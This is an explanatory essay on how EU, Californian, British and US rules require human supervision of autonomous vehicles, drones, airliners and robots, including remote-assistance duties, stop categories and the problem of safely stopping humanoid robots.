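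Legislators have also postponed the EU AI Act's oversight requirement for high-risk systems. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026) moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, the date that matters for robots (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The amendment also addresses the overlap between the Act and product laws (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026), so robot makers need to check whether their oversight duties come from the Act or from machinery law.

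### A supervisor who may only stop, start or move to safety

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is more specific. On 20 January 2027, it replaces a 2006 directive. It covers most machines, but not road vehicles, aircraft, military machines or research machines in temporary laboratory use.

The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery that can travel and work without an operator's constant involvement while all its essential safety functions are operating. A driverless forklift is an example, and a factory humanoid would seem to qualify. Where relevant, such a machine must have a "supervisory function", a remote link that sends a supervisor information and alerts. The supervisor does not have to watch all the time, but the machine must not be able to run when the function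 is inactive.

The supervisor may use this function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. To do so, they must be able to see the machine and its working area, directly or on a screen, and its protective devices must be working. The control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while carrying out the supervisor's orders. This guards against the mistake Uber made in Tempe, where the software held back braking partly to give a person time to act.

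The machine must also work in an enclosed zone, detect nearby people and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk assessment. The regulation's supervision rules do not specify how many machines one person may supervise or a response time.

Having staff steer a robot through a chore, as 1X planned for its household humanoid, goes beyond what this function allows. The regulation has separate requirements for remote-controlled mobile machinery, which must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control or a confirming signal doesn't arrive in time.

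### California and Britain

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. A California State Assembly (2026) background paper calls them the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018.

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets separate rules for remote assistants, who may advise a vehicle but not drive it, and remote drivers, who control it in real time. Remote drivers need a state permit, three years with a valid licence and a clean recent record, including no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years. Remote assistants need training and a valid driving licence, but the section on their qualifications does not specify which country must have issued it. Both must be able to immobilise the vehicle.

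The state requires each company to describe how it decides how many assistants to have available, but sets no ratio of assistants to cars. The company's safety case, a structured argument that the vehicles are acceptably safe, must cover what triggers a request for help, how quickly staff respond, and the average and longest signal delays.

Since 1 July 2026, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* has also required companies running driverless cars to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Whoever answers must know the car's situation. Staff must be able to immobilise the car, move it as an emergency official directs or let the official move it. If officials declare an area off limits, the company must order its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes. During the San Francisco power cut, one emergency worker spent 53 minutes on hold to Waymo,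 which the 30-second limit would prohibit. The limit does not apply to requests from the cars, so a car could still wait for an assistant in a junction where the traffic lights are out.

California also holds manufacturers accountable for traffic violations by their driverless cars. Police can now send the manufacturer a notice when they see one of its cars break a traffic law, and Inside Global Tech reports that the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours. Under California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department can also restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or driving conditions without withdrawing its permit. The department can treat a danger as an "imminent hazard" when severe injury is substantially likely before an investigation could finish. It gave this reason for barring Waymo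 from freeways.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. A car that needs constant monitoring by a person therefore does not qualify as self-driving.

The Act provides for two kinds of journey. In the first, a "user-in-charge" sits in the car and must take over if the car alerts them with enough warning. While the car drives itself, that person generally cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, but they remain responsible for things like insurance. In the second, nobody in the car has that role, and a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems. In both, the company that obtained the car's authorisation is accountable to the regulator for how the car drives.

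The immunity would not have protected the operator in Tempe, because Uber's car was a test vehicle that needed someone to watch it. For authorised cars, though, Britain has rejected blaming passengers for software they were not expected to monitor.

Most of Britain's Act is not yet in operation. In June 2025 the government said it would bring small passenger pilots forward to spring 2026 and aim to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. California's rules are therefore a better source of evidence for now, though Britain's Act is clearer about who is to blame.

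### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

Most commercial drones in the United States fly under a set of rules called Part 107. According to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, a pilot or a chain of observers must keep the drone in view throughout the flight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. A pilot also normally flies only one drone at a time, because Part 107 requires a waiver to fly more.

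On 7 August 2025 the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration proposed a rule, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Larger or riskier operations would need a certificate. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*, each certificate holder would appoint an operations supervisor to handle compliance and staff readiness and a flight coordinator to oversee individual flights. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025) adds that the supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and adequate training.

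For smaller operations under a simpler permit, the FAA proposed limiting each company to 100 active drones for package delivery and 25 for aerial surveying. These limits apply to the whole company, so they do not establish that one coordinator could safely oversee 100 drones. The timings of inspection-drone pilots suggested a limit of about ten per person. Delivery drones may need less attention, but a company would have to demonstrate that.

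The FAA sent its final Part 108 rule for White House review on 10 July 2026 without making the contents public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule was still under review on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Until it takes effect, operators need Part 107 waivers or another existing approval for these flights.

### One pilot in an airliner

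European and American rules require at least two pilots on an airliner, although the autopilot does most of the flying in cruise. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot rest during cruise while the other stays at the controls, which would allow airlines to carry fewer pilots on long flights.

A group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre studied this idea for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which published the results in June 2025. The researchers concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that such flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. If the only pilot on duty fell ill or asleep, nobody else would be in the cockpit to notice, or to catch that pilot's mistakes. Toilet breaks would also be a problem. A resting pilot called back in an emergency might be groggy and would know little about what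 had happened.

This means that supporters of one-pilot cruise have not met the burden of proof, though it does not prove that the practice is dangerous. The burden should be high for an aircraft carrying hundreds of people. An airliner cannot stop in mid-air and wait for help, whereas many delivery drones can land or return to base by themselves. EASA's next step is to study cockpit technology that could detect an incapacitated pilot or take over more of the work, which would also benefit two-pilot crews.

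### Industrial robots and the stop button

Factory robots have long worked without anyone watching them continuously. The main international standard for them, ISO 10218, has a new 2025 edition, with one part covering the robot and another covering the complete installation. Companies often follow a standard to show that they have met their legal duties, although the standard itself is not a law.

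ISO 10218:2025 requires an assessment of the risks, reliable safety controls and a way to stop the robot in an emergency. Where people share the robot's space, designers can limit the force of any contact, or make the robot slow down and stop as someone approaches. In the second method, the robot must keep at least this distance from a person:

S = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + B + M

Here vₕ and vᵣ are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, Tᵣ is the time the system takes to react, and Tₛ is the time the robot then takes to stop. B is the robot's braking distance, and M is a margin for reaching hands and measurement errors. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm moving at 1 metre per second. If the arm reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3, the distance is about 0.9 metres plus the margin.

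A humanoid might need two seconds to slow down and kneel. At the same speeds, the distance grows to about 4.5 metres plus the margin, which would leave little room for people in many workplaces.

### Why cutting the power can make a humanoid fall

Engineers distinguish three ways to stop a machine. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors at once. A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the machine to a halt, then cuts their power. A category 2 stop leaves the power on after the machine has halted. Emergency stops normally have to be category 0 or 1, so that a software fault cannot restart the machine.

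Cutting the power can safely stop an arm bolted to the floor, because brakes can lock its joints. A humanoid stays upright only by constantly adjusting its joints and feet. Without power its legs may fold, and even with its joints locked by brakes, it can still topple if it stops mid-stride. If a stiff robot 1.7 metres tall falls like a uniform rod pivoting at its feet, a 2° lean grows to 45° in about 1.3 seconds, and the robot's head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h.

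A category 1 stop could let the robot kneel before losing power, but kneeling depends on the motors, sensors and balance software, and a fault in any of these may be why someone pressed the button. The robot might also be on stairs, carrying a load or standing over a person. Designers could use a wheeled base that stands without power, make the balance system much more reliable, or keep people out of falling distance. A remote supervisor with a stop button does not remove the problem, because the robot still needs a safe state to stop in.

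In 2025, ISO began work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that must actively balance. It is still in development, and ISO standards commonly take about three years. Until it is ready, manufacturers have to combine general machinery rules with their own risk assessments, and buyers have no agreed test for whether a humanoid stops safely.

### A person on board or proof of safety?

In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required a trained human operator in every heavy driverless lorry, but the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it. His reason was that existing law already let the regulator set suitable rules (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). In April 2026 the regulator lifted its ban on driverless vehicles over 10,001 pounds (Insurance Journal, 2026). Companies must first complete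 500,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one.

A rule that requires a person on board is easy to enforce, since a police officer can look in the cab. It offers some protection against faults that nobody predicted, and it doesn't depend on a company's own statistics. But it relies on the person to notice a failure and respond well, which becomes less likely as failures become rarer. It can also remain in force after the problem it was meant to solve is gone, because lawmakers have to change it before companies can use a safer design.

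Performance standards let companies choose between better machines and more staff, but regulators then have to measure safety. California requires only 50,000 test miles at each stage for ordinary self-driving cars. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, which gives them an 83% chance of driving that far without one. Completing the test without an injury crash is therefore weak evidence that a driverless car is safer than a person. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no worse than that of American drivers. That is slightly more than Waymo's cars had driven by mid-2026.

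The regulator must therefore rely heavily on the company's safety case before deployment and on its own power to intervene afterwards. The department used this power to ban Waymo from freeways, but only after Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered closed roads.

Requiring a person makes most sense where a machine cannot stop safely and has no adequate safety record, as with one-pilot airliners. Lawmakers could attach a review date and state what evidence would end the requirement. For machines that can stop safely, a response-time limit is usually better than a fixed ratio of people to robots, because the number of staff needed depends on how often the robots need help and how many need it at once. California's 30-second rule is a good model, but it would be stronger if it also covered requests for help sent by the vehicles themselves and required companies to prove they could meet it during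 a citywide power cut.
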